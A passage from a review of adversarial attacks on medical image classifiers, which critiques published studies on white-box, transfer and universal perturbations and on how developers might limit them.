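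The multi-class results also weaken the claim that medical images are easier to attack than everyday ones. If untargeted attacks get easier as classes are added, they should be easier still on ImageNet, and Ma and colleagues cite work on everyday images that found defence generally harder with more classes. Goodfellow and colleagues' ImageNet demonstration also needed a change of just one 8-bit step per pixel. It used a single picture, so it proves little about the average, but it shows that such a small change can also be enough outside medicine.

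A fair test of whether medical classifiers are easier to attack than others would train the same architecture on ImageNet and on each medical task, run the same untargeted attack on each model, and compare the perturbation sizes at which 99% of attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues give no such figure for ImageNet. Medical classifiers are easy to attack, but they have not been shown to be easier to attack than other classifiers.

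### Two proposed causes

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for why medical models are so easy to attack. The first is that rich biological texture may draw the network's attention to regions unrelated to the diagnosis. Their saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would alter the loss most, showed a much larger sensitive area on some medical images than on everyday photographs.

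The size of that area matters because of how FGSM adds up small effects. For a small budget, the rise in the loss is roughly

ΔL ≈ ε · Σ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel value i. Take an image with 150,528 values, a budget of 1/255 on a 0 to 1 scale and a model that gives the true class a probability of 0.80. If the gradients have an average size of 0.0005, the loss rises by about 0.30 and the probability falls to 0.60, so the answer survives. If the average is 0.002, the loss rises by 1.18, the probability falls to 0.25 and the answer flips.

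The evidence for texture consists of maps of a few images, and Ma and colleagues concede that everyday photographs can be complex too. They put more weight on the second explanation, that ResNet-50 is too large for these tasks. They argue that when a network has far more capacity than the task needs, its loss rises steeply around each image. In a middle layer of the network, the medical images produced much simpler patterns than the everyday ones. They also link this simplicity to another finding, that attacked medical images are easy to detect.

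To examine the steepness of the loss directly, they shifted images in two directions at once, one computed from the attacked model and one from separately trained surrogates, by up to 8/255 in each. The loss rose sharply around the medical images but stayed fairly flat around the everyday ones. This is better evidence of a difference between the two kinds of image than the 8/255 figure, though it also comes from a few examples.

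However, saying that the loss is steep nearly restates that the network is vulnerable. The causal claim is about the network's size, and testing it would mean training smaller networks on the same images to see whether they resist attacks better. Ma and colleagues attacked only ResNet-50. Paschali and colleagues' results on skin images point the other way, since the compact MobileNet lost far more accuracy to FGSM than the much larger Inception-v4. Those were black-box attacks, so the difference may lie in how well the perturbations transferred, but neither study shows that a smaller network would be safer.

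### Counting pixels instead of limiting each one

Another way to measure the size of a perturbation is to count the changed pixels, however much each one changes. This count is called the L0 norm, while the budget ε limits the L∞ norm. In the extreme case, an attack changes only one pixel.

The linear classifier from the first section shows why changing one pixel is usually not enough. A faint change to every value shifted its score by 1.5. One pixel has three colour values, each with a weight of size 0.001, so changing it from black to white shifts the score by at most 3 × 0.001 = 0.003. The attacker would have to change 500 pixels this much, about 1% of the image, to shift the score by 1.5. Real networks are not linear, and one-pixel attacks have fooled some of them, but the one-pixel attack Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tried failed on all 200 of their X-rays.

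In *Adversarial attack on deep learning-based dermatoscopic image recognition systems* (2020), Allyn, Allou and colleagues trained a generator network that takes in a skin image and produces a perturbation the size of the whole image. They trained it to make the classifier call everything a melanocytic naevus (an ordinary mole) while keeping the altered image close to the original. They state no perturbation budget, so we can't place the study on either scale of size. They write in the abstract that adversarial attacks can disrupt an algorithm by modifying a single pixel, which makes the study easy to mistake for a successful single-pixel attack on a medical system.

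Allyn and colleagues, most of them hospital doctors, needed less than five hours of human work and a personal computer with a gaming graphics card for their attack. Two observers looked at a random sample of 50 images and did no better than chance, flagging 58.3% of the altered images and 57.5% of the unaltered ones.

### What accuracy hides when one class is common

Allyn and colleagues trained a classifier on 8,012 of the HAM10000 skin images, which cover seven diagnoses, and tested it on the other 2,003. Their attack succeeded completely, making the classifier call every test image a naevus. Accuracy fell only from 84% to 67% because two-thirds of the test images are naevi.

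The classifier recognised 58% of the melanomas before the attack and none afterwards, while its recognition rate for naevi rose from 94% to 100%. The average recognition rate across the seven diagnoses, with each counted equally, fell from 68% to 14%. A program that always gives the same answer would also score 14%, or one in seven.

The same arithmetic hid a weakness that Ma and colleagues' X-ray classifier had before any attack. Its accuracy was 93.99%, but they reported an "AUC" of only 61.25%, or 0.61. Finlayson and colleagues reported almost the same accuracy on this task, 94.9%, but an AUROC of 0.937.

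Part of the gap probably comes from the calculation. If you compute an AUROC from yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities, many pairs of images are ties, each tie counts as half, and the result collapses to

(sensitivity + specificity) / 2

where sensitivity is the share of diseased images that the model flags and specificity the share of healthy ones that it clears. Ma and colleagues' skin figures fit this formula exactly. Suppose that their 533 test images were 398 benign and 135 malignant, and that the model got 385 and 82 of them right. Accuracy is then 87.62% and the average of the two rates 78.74%, both as published. So the 0.61 is probably not a ranking score, and one shouldn't compare it with Finlayson and colleagues' 0.937.

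The result is still poor. In a set of 1,000 X-rays, 40 of them showing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), a model that finds 10 of the 40 and clears 931 of the 960 healthy ones is right 941 times, an accuracy of 94.1%. It detects 25% of the collapsed lungs and clears 97% of the healthy X-rays, which average to 61%. The accuracy and the average are both close to the published figures. Such a model misses three in four collapsed lungs, and a program that always answered "no finding" would be more accurate, at 96%. Collapsed lungs were probably rarer in Ma and colleagues' data than in Finlayson and colleagues', because Ma and colleagues kept pneumothorax X-rays only if they had no other label, while Finlayson and colleagues also included those with other diseases.

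Of the X-ray classifier's 941 correct answers in the example, 931 are for healthy patients. An attack that reverses all 941 produces 931 false alarms and hides ten collapsed lungs. Because the model detected so little disease before the attack, the 0.00% in the table is mostly evidence that an attacker can make healthy lungs look diseased to it.

The skin classifier shows the opposite pattern. The published FGSM figures fit if 135 of the 385 correctly classified moles kept their correct label after the attack, but only 5 of the 82 correctly classified melanomas did. In that case, a single step of FGSM made the model miss 94% of the melanomas it had found, and the 29.98% accuracy that made it look resistant comes almost entirely from moles.

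### Pitfalls in testing chest X-ray models

X-rays add a complication that a two-class test removes: a patient can have several diseases at once. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, a paper for a workshop on AI safety, reviewed 16 studies of attacks on chest X-ray classifiers. Every study used a single dataset. By their count, nine tested only two-class models, nine tested only one network design, and only five went beyond white-box attacks. They also found that most of the defences had been weak or already broken. (They misreport one result, writing that vulnerability fell with more labels in Ma and colleagues' experiment, when it rose.)

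The review is useful, and its main complaint is fair: a result from one network and one dataset may not hold for the next. Their own experiment is less convincing. They took six DenseNet-121 networks, each with outputs for 18 diseases and each trained on different X-rays, and attacked them using PGD with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255 on an unstated pixel scale. To allow for several diseases per image, they measured

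k-accuracy = (labels shared by the model's top k and the true top k) / k

If the true labels are effusion, atelectasis and infiltration, and the model's top three labels are effusion, mass and atelectasis, the score for k = 3 is 2/3. For k = 1, only the model's top label counts. The table shows the scores on attacked images from ChestX-ray14, the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

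| Training data of the attacked model | k = 1, white-box | k = 1, attack computed on the other models | k = 3, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (ChestX-ray14) | 13.78% | 15.66–15.81% | 21.41% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 1.31–1.38% | 6.28% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 9.00–9.97% | 34.94% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 8.00–8.47% | 27.94% |
| RSNA | 8.09% | 7.09–7.28% | 21.16% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest combined | 4.78% | 2.25–2.53% | 32.12% |

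Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the NIH model is ten times as robust as the CheXpert model, and that earlier reports of 100% attack success are "far from true". The results don't support these conclusions, because there is no score for the unattacked images. A score of 14% under attack could be a small drop from 16% or a large drop from 80%.

The results contain other warning signs. Three of the six models scored higher under a white-box attack than under attacks computed on other models, although a white-box attack should do the most damage. Within each row, the k = 1 score also hardly depends on which other model the attacker used, as one would expect if the score mostly reflected something about the attacked model other than the attack. And when Ghamizi and colleagues raised the budget from 0.5/255 to 4/255, the k = 1 score rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. They call this unexpected and suggest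 that 25 steps are too few for the larger budget. But the k = 3 score fell from 34.56% to 13%, so the attack was having some effect.

The measure may be part of the problem. More than half the X-rays in the NIH collection carry no disease label, so all 18 of their true values are zero and there is no "true top k" to match. The definition includes no rule for breaking the tie. Picking labels at random would score 5.6% on average for k = 1 and 16.7% for k = 3, and several scores in the table are near or below those levels.

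Changing k alone changes how the models rank for robustness. The NIH model falls from first place at k = 1 to fourth at k = 3, while the model trained on combined data rises from fifth to second. Which model such a table shows as "most robust" therefore depends partly on the measure used.

Ghamizi and colleagues also want the measurement to reflect how serious an error is. They built a table of how rarely each pair of diseases occurs together in the NIH labels and defined RISK as the sum of the model's output probabilities, each weighted by that rarity. For example, if pneumothorax has a rarity of 0.9 alongside infiltration and atelectasis has a rarity of 0.1, an attack that moves the model's output from 0.7 atelectasis and 0.2 pneumothorax to the reverse raises RISK from 0.25 to 0.65. Attacks aimed at these implausible labels lowered the scores further, with the NIH model's k = 1 accuracy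 falling from 13.78% to 2.69%.

Weighing errors by severity makes sense, but rarity is a doubtful measure of harm. A radiologist might look again if the output shows a combination of diseases that hardly ever occurs. If an attack erases a collapsed lung from the output, nothing odd remains to prompt a second look, and a missed collapsed lung can kill the patient.

### A success rate without a starting point

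A missing baseline is a more serious problem in a large recent study. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested 3,500 combinations of dataset, network, attack and perturbation budget on images that included skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. As the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the white-box success rate for the convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%. They conclude that attack success and perturbation size are largely independent and that studies should report both.

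The setup suggests a simpler explanation. Curl and colleagues used networks with their ImageNet weights "without fine-tuning", so the networks had learned to recognize everyday objects but had never been trained to diagnose anything. The study also defines success as the share of images that the model classifies wrongly after the attack, including those it already got wrong. If a model gets 10 of 100 images right by luck, an attack that changes nothing has a success rate of 90%.

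Curl and colleagues' success rate would stay near 93% regardless of the size of the change if it counted every wrong answer and most answers were wrong before the attack. They do not report the error rate on unaltered images. A meaningful rate would count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Size mattered a great deal where the classifiers had learned the task. In Ma and colleagues' two-class X-ray test, FGSM reduced accuracy to 16.26% at 0.3/255 and 1.90% at 1/255. Curl and colleagues' advice to report image quality alongside success is sensible, but their success rates, including the high rates of transfer between models, provide very little evidence about diagnostic software.

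### Measuring the likely case instead of the worst

All these attacks look for the worst image within the budget. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that this may not represent real medical use, and they measure how often a random change causes an error. For an image x with true label y, probabilistic robustness is

R(x, γ) = Pr( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn at random and ‖δ‖ ≤ γ

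Here f is the classifier, δ is the random change and γ is the largest size allowed for that change. To estimate R, one draws many random changes and counts how often the classifier's answer stays correct. If it stays correct in 970 of 1,000 draws, R is about 0.97.

Worst-case and probabilistic measurements of robustness can give completely different results. The linear classifier fails in the worst case, but random changes of the same size barely affect its score, so its probabilistic robustness is effectively 1. No feasible number of random draws would find the pattern that FGSM finds in one step.

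The result also depends on the choice of random changes. Zhang and colleagues used changes that happen by accident, such as blur and shifts in brightness, and tested two networks on microscope images of 9 classes of bowel tissue. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was about 77% under changes in colour saturation but only 40% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images, but its probabilistic robustness under motion blur was about the same, at 41%.

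A clinic worried about a shaky camera will find these figures more useful than an accuracy of 0.00% under PGD. But they give no assurance against an attacker, who computes the change instead of drawing it at random.

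## Attacks by someone who does not have the model

The success of a black-box attack depends largely on how closely the attacker's surrogate model resembles the target. Finlayson and colleagues tested only a surrogate that closely matched the target, but later studies varied the resemblance and measured how much each difference weakened the attack.

### Why a perturbation can fool a second model

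A classifier's decision boundary is the set of images for which it scores two answers equally. An attack changes an image so that it crosses the surrogate's boundary, and if the target's boundary is close by, the same change moves the image across both.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries on handwritten digits and malware. For two networks that classified digits, the average image lay 1.64 from the first network's boundary in the direction of the attack, measured as a straight-line distance with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation of length about 2 would therefore usually fool both networks. They used a length of 5, which for these small images equals a change of about 46 grey levels out of 255 at every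 pixel. The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* had already reported in 2016 that the boundaries of different image networks align well.

Attacks do not always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues also built a version of the digit task on which perturbations did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), transfer depends on how similarly two models arrange their internal features. Attacks transferred 98% of the time between the most similar pairs of models, 33% between moderately similar pairs and 5% between dissimilar pairs.

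The worse the surrogate matches the target, the more the attacker has to change the image. The linear classifier from the first section gave a healthy image a disease score of −1.39, and each of its 150,528 weights had a size of 0.001. An attacker who has those weights can raise the score to zero by moving every input by 0.009 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 2.4 grey levels. If the attacker has only a surrogate whose weights match the target's in sign 70% of the time, then 70% of the changes raise the target's score and 30% lower it. The net effect is 40% as large, so the attacker needs 5.9 grey levels. If 55% of the signs agree, the attacker needs 23.5 levels, and if only half agree, the changes cancel out, whatever their size.

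### Splitting the data and shuffling the noise

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested how much each kind of similarity helps the attacker. Their attacker wants any wrong answer and can alter images, but can neither see the target's weights nor send it trial images. They used three tasks:

- referable retinopathy in the Kaggle photographs
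- all 14 diseases, plus "no finding", in ChestX-ray14, with the AUROC averaged over the classes
- breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, in small patches cut from microscope images

They split the training and validation images into two equal halves with no patient in common, and developed the target on one half. They trained the surrogate on the same half, on the other half, or on 50% of the other half. For the retinal task, these sets contained about 39,000, 39,000 and 19,500 photographs. The networks were Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, some pretrained on ImageNet and others trained from random weights.

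The attacks were FGSM and a 20-step PGD, and most of the results are averages of the two. The main limit on the change to each pixel was ε = 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 2.55 grey levels, which is probably the limit Finlayson and colleagues used.

As a control, Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled each perturbation's values among the pixels. Shuffling keeps the same values but changes their positions, which makes it a closer match to the attack than the random noise Paschali and colleagues used. FGSM lowered the AUROC of retinal classifiers trained from scratch from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled perturbations lowered it only to 0.85. On X-rays and pathology patches, the shuffled version had no measurable effect at this budget.

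### Shared pretraining

The table gives the AUROC under attack when the target and surrogate were trained on the same images. Before the attack, the pretrained targets scored 0.94 on retinal photographs, 0.78 on X-rays and 0.87 on pathology patches. Those trained from scratch scored 0.86, 0.75 and 0.87, respectively.

| Architecture | Target | Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
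| Same | Pretrained | Pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Scratch | Scratch | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Scratch | Pretrained | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | Pretrained | Scratch | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different | Pretrained | Pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Scratch | Scratch | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Scratch | Pretrained | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | Pretrained | Scratch | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

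On retinal photographs, the attack worked best when the surrogate and target were both pretrained, completely reversing the target's ranking. The match between the two models helped the attacker, not a general weakness in the pretrained target, which kept an AUROC of 0.80 when the surrogate was trained from scratch. That was the highest AUROC in the same-architecture rows.

This match may arise because pretrained networks with the same architecture start from identical weights and end up with similar ones. The networks may also keep some of the visual features learned from everyday photographs. Identical starting weights can't be the whole explanation, because the retinal AUROC still fell to 0.24 when attacks were transferred between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, which have no weights in common.

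The results fit the idea that networks retain features from pretraining, at least for two of the tasks. Pretraining raised the AUROC on unattacked images by 0.08 for retinal photographs and 0.03 for X-rays, and it increased the transfer of attacks more for retinal photographs. Bortsova and colleagues infer that a network keeps more of its pretrained features when it gains more from pretraining.

In pathology, pretraining didn't improve clean AUROC, and it reduced transfer instead of increasing it. With the same architecture, attacks between pretrained models left an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.41 between models trained from scratch. If the networks had forgotten their pretraining, the two figures should be about equal, and retained features don't explain the reversal either. The difference was much smaller between different architectures (0.75 against 0.71). The test used only eight networks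 per task, four of each architecture, so quirks in a few training runs could account for some of the reversal. The result may not hold for newer pathology models, which are pretrained on tissue images instead of everyday photographs.

An attacker may not even need to train a surrogate for the medical task. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, attacked models using only the public pretrained network (the backbone) that the developers had started from. The backbone B turns an image into a list of features. Their attack takes PGD steps that increase

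1 − cos( B(x), B(x′) )

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The attack needs no labels and no diagnosis. It only makes the backbone's description of the image as different as possible from the original description, in the hope that whatever classifier the developer has built on top will then go wrong.

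They tested this on everyday images, including pets and flowers, with 352 models built from 21 backbones. An attacker who had only the backbone did about as well as one who had also copied every detail of the later training. They also report that their attack beat a "strong" attack that sends trial images to the target, but they allowed that attack only ten trials per image and say such attacks need thousands. Surrogate attacks were much less effective against models whose developers had retrained all the weights than against models where they had trained only the last layers. This is some reassurance for medicine, where full retraining is common.

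### Different training images

According to Bortsova and colleagues, every earlier black-box study in medical imaging had trained the surrogate and the target on the same images. An outsider can do that if the developer used a public dataset, but not if the images came from a hospital's own archive. The next table shows the effect of training the two models on different images. All models in the table were trained from scratch, with AUROCs of 0.86, 0.75 and 0.87 on unaltered images.

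| Architecture | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same as target | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | Half of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Same as target | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Half of the other half | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

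When the attacker's surrogate model had a different architecture from the target and was trained on half as many images, all from other patients, the attack lowered the retinal AUROC only from 0.86 to 0.80. When the architectures matched, switching to other patients left the AUROC under attack 0.12 higher, and halving the number of images raised it by another 0.19. A surrogate trained on fewer images is probably also worse at reading retinal photographs, so the attack may have weakened partly for that reason and not only because the surrogate had seen different patients.

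In practice, the differences would usually be larger. Both halves came from the same dataset, with the same mix of cameras and the same people grading the images. A hospital's private archive may differ from a public dataset in both its cameras and its graders.

The data test left out pretrained models, which the attacker does best against, but another test included them. Bortsova and colleagues trained targets on only a tenth of one half of the data, about 3,900 retinal photographs, and attacked them with surrogates trained on all of the other half. This is like the situation of a hospital that builds a model from its own small archive and faces an attacker with a large public dataset.

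| Target and surrogate | Condition | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained | No attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Both pretrained | Same architecture | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Both pretrained | Different architecture | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Both from scratch | No attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Both from scratch | Same architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Both from scratch | Different architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

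Keeping the images private did not protect the pretrained retinal model. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13, and even an attacker with the wrong architecture lowered it to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The retinal model trained from scratch hardly changed, but its AUROC was only 0.61 before the attack, which is little better than guessing and too low for clinical use. The pathology model trained from scratch is a better example of resistance, because it was fairly accurate and its AUROC fell only from 0.81 to 0.78.

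In this test, pretraining slightly increased transfer in pathology too, so pathology images do not always show the reversal seen in the earlier test.

Similar factors matter outside medicine. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 networks to recognise manipulated pictures of faces and compared pairs that differed in one respect at a time. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to eight grey levels (8/255 on a 0 to 1 scale). With AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, sharing an architecture raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, sharing pretraining by 9 and sharing training data by 3. With a version of the CW attack designed to survive small rotations and shifts, the increases were 13, 21 and 19 points. The most important similarity therefore depends on the attack, so a developer who removes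 only one may not remove the one that matters most.

### Do the changes become visible before they work?

Ma and colleagues had called medical images "much easier" to attack because tiny white-box perturbations were enough. Bortsova and colleagues disagree. They write that perturbations in their black-box tests became visible before they did much damage, so medical systems "may not be very easy to attack". They tested this by raising the perturbation budget step by step. The table shows the AUROC under FGSM, with the shuffled control in brackets.

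| Budget in grey levels | Retina | Chest X-ray | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.56 (0.85) | 0.61 (0.75) | 0.70 (0.87) |
| 2.55 | 0.44 (0.85) | 0.55 (0.75) | 0.56 (0.87) |
| 5.1 | 0.32 (0.79) | 0.51 (0.74) | 0.38 (0.87) |
| 7.7 | 0.33 (0.73) | 0.52 (0.72) | 0.33 (0.87) |

They judged changes of 2.55 levels to be visible but subtle on X-rays and almost imperceptible on retinal photographs and skin images. Larger changes became noticeable on all three. On X-rays, FGSM never lowered the AUROC below 0.51, however large the changes.

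The conclusion is too broad, because every model in this test was trained from scratch. At the same 2.55 levels, perturbations from a pretrained surrogate took a pretrained retinal classifier with the same architecture from 0.94 to 0.00. No attack could be stronger, and they judged the changes almost imperceptible. Their claim is better supported for X-rays, and for attackers whose surrogate is a poor match for the target. It also depends on what counts as strong. A retinal classifier with an AUROC of 0.44 is useless for screening, but a fraudster who needs to change one particular patient's result may want a more reliable attack.

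The first authors judged whether the changes were visible by comparing the altered and original images side by side. They say a blinded study with medical experts would be a better test.

FGSM also did more damage than PGD on retinal photographs (0.44 against 0.56 at 2.55 levels), although PGD is usually the stronger attack in white-box tests. PGD may fit its changes too closely to the surrogate. It also altered the images less overall, since FGSM always changes every pixel by the maximum allowed. A developer who tests transfer only with the attack that works best in white-box tests could underestimate the risk.

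### Two attacks from 2025

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, tried to improve transfer by changing only the lesion. One network outlines the lesion, and a second, the generator, produces a perturbation that the method adds only inside the outline. The generator learns to minimise

L = −L_adv − L_CAM + 0.5 · L_LBP

L_adv is the surrogate's cross-entropy loss on the altered image. L_CAM measures how much the alteration changes the map of regions the surrogate relies on. L_LBP measures the damage to fine texture, using a code that records, for each pixel, which of its eight neighbours are at least as bright. Training therefore rewards the generator for misleading the surrogate and moving the map away from the lesion, and penalises it for disturbing the texture. The aim is to fool other networks in the same way, since they may also rely on the lesion.

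The tests used four architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet. On seven skin diagnoses from HAM10000, LatAtk succeeded on 43% to 86% of images, depending on the pair of models, compared with 16% to 33% for PGD. On five retinopathy grades from APTOS 2019, another public dataset, LatAtk averaged 90%, but PGD also reached up to 94%. On a simpler skin task with only two classes, benign and malignant, LatAtk averaged 37%, less than two percentage points above the best competing attack.

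These comparisons may be unreliable. One rival method, VMI-FGSM, has the same 57.81% success rate against ResNet-50 on the seven skin diagnoses whether the surrogate is VGG16, DenseNet or Inception-v3. Its success rates against two other targets also repeat across surrogates. Different surrogates produce different perturbations, so results identical to two decimal places suggest a mistake in the experiment or the reporting.

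Li and colleagues also give the perturbation budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, without stating the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these budgets equal 2.55 and 25.5 grey levels. A change of 25 levels confined to a mole might alter what a dermatologist sees in it, and the image would then no longer be an adversarial example. They measured similarity with an index computed over the whole image, which stays high when most of the image is unchanged, and did not have doctors check it.

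Li and colleagues used the same training set for the surrogate and target models in each task, and left attackers who don't know the training data to future work. LatAtk's success rates should therefore be compared with the rows in Bortsova and colleagues' tables that favor the attacker.

In *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, a workshop paper at the computer vision conference ICCV, Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025) used "black-box" in another sense. They added noise to skin images and tested ResNet-50 and several EfficientNet classifiers on them. The noise was uniformly random, shaped by a Gaussian mask, or confined to a region outlined by a segmentation model. Accuracy fell by up to 23.75%, and the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by up to 50%.

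This method uses no surrogate, so there was no second set of training images to vary. It is closer to a test of image quality than to the attacks above. Enough noise can do harm, though. Bortsova and colleagues' shuffled control lowered the retinal AUROC from 0.86 to 0.73 at 7.7 grey levels.

### Should developers hide how a model was built?

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to make a good surrogate harder to build when a product's users may have a motive to manipulate the result and a way to alter the input unnoticed. They recommend not disclosing the architecture, the pretraining, the names of the public datasets used, or details of the patients, scanners and protocols behind the images. They also recommend considering unusual architectures, private data and training from scratch, provided that performance doesn't drop much. They say developers should still publish how they evaluated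 the product and on what data, so that others can check that it is safe.

In one study, an attacker who wrongly assumed that a retinal model was trained from scratch, and also picked the wrong architecture, lowered its AUROC only from 0.94 to 0.86. When the attacker correctly assumed ImageNet pretraining but still picked the wrong architecture, the AUROC fell to 0.24. ImageNet pretraining is so common that an attacker would guess it first, and there are only a few popular architectures to try.

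Secrecy also does little against someone who can keep trying. When Mamede and colleagues averaged over all possible surrogates, a perturbation fooled the target on 7% of images with one attack and 20% with the other. When they instead counted the images on which a perturbation from any surrogate worked, the figure rose to 64%, although they had excluded every surrogate with the target's architecture or its full training set. An attacker could reach that figure only by submitting many versions of each image and seeing which one worked. They conclude that hiding details does not make a model robust. Given the gap between 7% and 64%, limiting trial submissions may protect a product more than hiding its design.

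An attacker who cannot test trial images on the model is mostly guessing. According to Arakelyan and colleagues, *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found it almost impossible to predict reliably whether a given image will fool an unseen model. Even with trials, attackers may find it harder to succeed than laboratory studies suggest. Some studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 trial images, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (Wu et al., 2025) found that attacks worked less well when aimed directly at commercial cloud services.

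Training from scratch harms patients even without an attack, because it makes the model less accurate. On clean retinal photographs, the AUROC was 0.86 instead of 0.94, so the model ranked a diseased eye below a healthy one in 14% of pairs instead of 6%. For the small retinal dataset, the share of misranked pairs rose from 12% to 39%. Few clinics should accept this loss of accuracy to make a hypothetical attack harder.

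Hiding the training data also makes it harder for hospitals to find a model's weaknesses. Because ChestX-ray14 is public, outsiders learned that many of its pneumothorax images show a chest drain. A hospital that knows a product was trained on those images can check whether the product misses collapsed lungs when there is no drain. If the developer conceals the dataset's name, the hospital has no reason to run that check, and published test results will reveal the problem only if someone happened to report images with and without drains separately. Clinics also need details of the patients and scanners in the training data to judge whether the model has learned from people and equipment like their own.

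Developers should keep the weights private, because white-box attacks succeed almost every time. They can also withhold the exact architecture with little harm to anyone. The case for hiding the training data is much weaker, because unsuitable training data causes errors that affect ordinary patients, and an attack on a pretrained retinal model succeeded even when the attacker had none of its training images.

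## One pattern that works on many images

Apart from the visible patch, the attacks so far need a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker must have the patient's picture before computing one. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on most images the attacker adds it to, so it can be computed without the patient's picture. It changes pixels slightly across the whole image, whereas a patch covers only part of it.

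### How an algorithm builds the pattern

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea on everyday photographs. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern, v, and goes through a set of images one at a time. If adding v to an image already changes the model's answer, the algorithm moves on. If not, it looks for the smallest extra change, Δv, that pushes the altered image across the decision boundary, and updates the pattern:

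v ← Π( v + Δv )

As in PGD, Π brings the result back within a size limit. Suppose the limit is 10 grey levels out of 255. At one pixel, the algorithm adds 6 for the first image and 7 for the second, and Π cuts the total from 13 to 10. The algorithm then subtracts 3 for a third image, leaving 7. A change made for one image can stop the pattern from working on an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes through the images and stops once the pattern works on enough of them. Attacking a new image then takes one addition per pixel value.

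Computed under this limit from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the patterns changed the answers of six networks on 78% to 94% of photographs the algorithm had not used. This share, called the fooling rate, is based on comparing answers before and after the attack, so a pattern that changes no answers scores zero even on a bad classifier.

In the linear classifier from the first section, the same direction raises the disease score for every image, so a single pattern moves all of them towards "diseased". Real networks have curved boundaries, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the shortest paths from different images across these boundaries mostly lie in a small set of related directions. A random pattern drawn from that set fooled 38% of new images, compared with 10% for an ordinary random pattern of the same size.

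### Three medical tasks and seven architectures

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, tried this on skin images with seven possible diagnoses, on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and on a task they call referable diabetic retinopathy. That task uses optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section and look quite unlike the retinal photographs in the earlier sections. Only one of the task's four classes, diabetic macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), is a diabetic disease. The others are abnormal new vessels under the retina, deposits called drusen, and normal retinas.

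The attacker in this study has the target model's weights and all its training images. The researchers used FGSM to find each correction because it takes less computation than the original method and also allows targeted attacks. For targeted attacks, they used the algorithm from *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019), which keeps a correction only if it moves the current image into the desired class.

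The table gives the fooling rates of the untargeted patterns, with random patterns of the same size in brackets.

| Architecture | Skin | OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 92.2% (14.1%) | 70.2% (1.0%) | 81.7% (2.4%) |
| VGG16 | 87.6% (4.9%) | 72.4% (0.2%) | 49.8% (2.2%) |
| VGG19 | 89.2% (5.2%) | 72.8% (0.4%) | 49.3% (3.9%) |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% (11.6%) | 71.2% (1.1%) | 72.6% (7.2%) |
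| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 94.5% (16.7%) | 69.6% (1.4%) | 78.0% (2.6%) |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.8% (12.0%) | 68.8% (1.3%) | 69.8% (3.9%) |
| DenseNet-169 | 93.8% (11.7%) | 50.3% (1.3%) | 67.6% (2.8%) |

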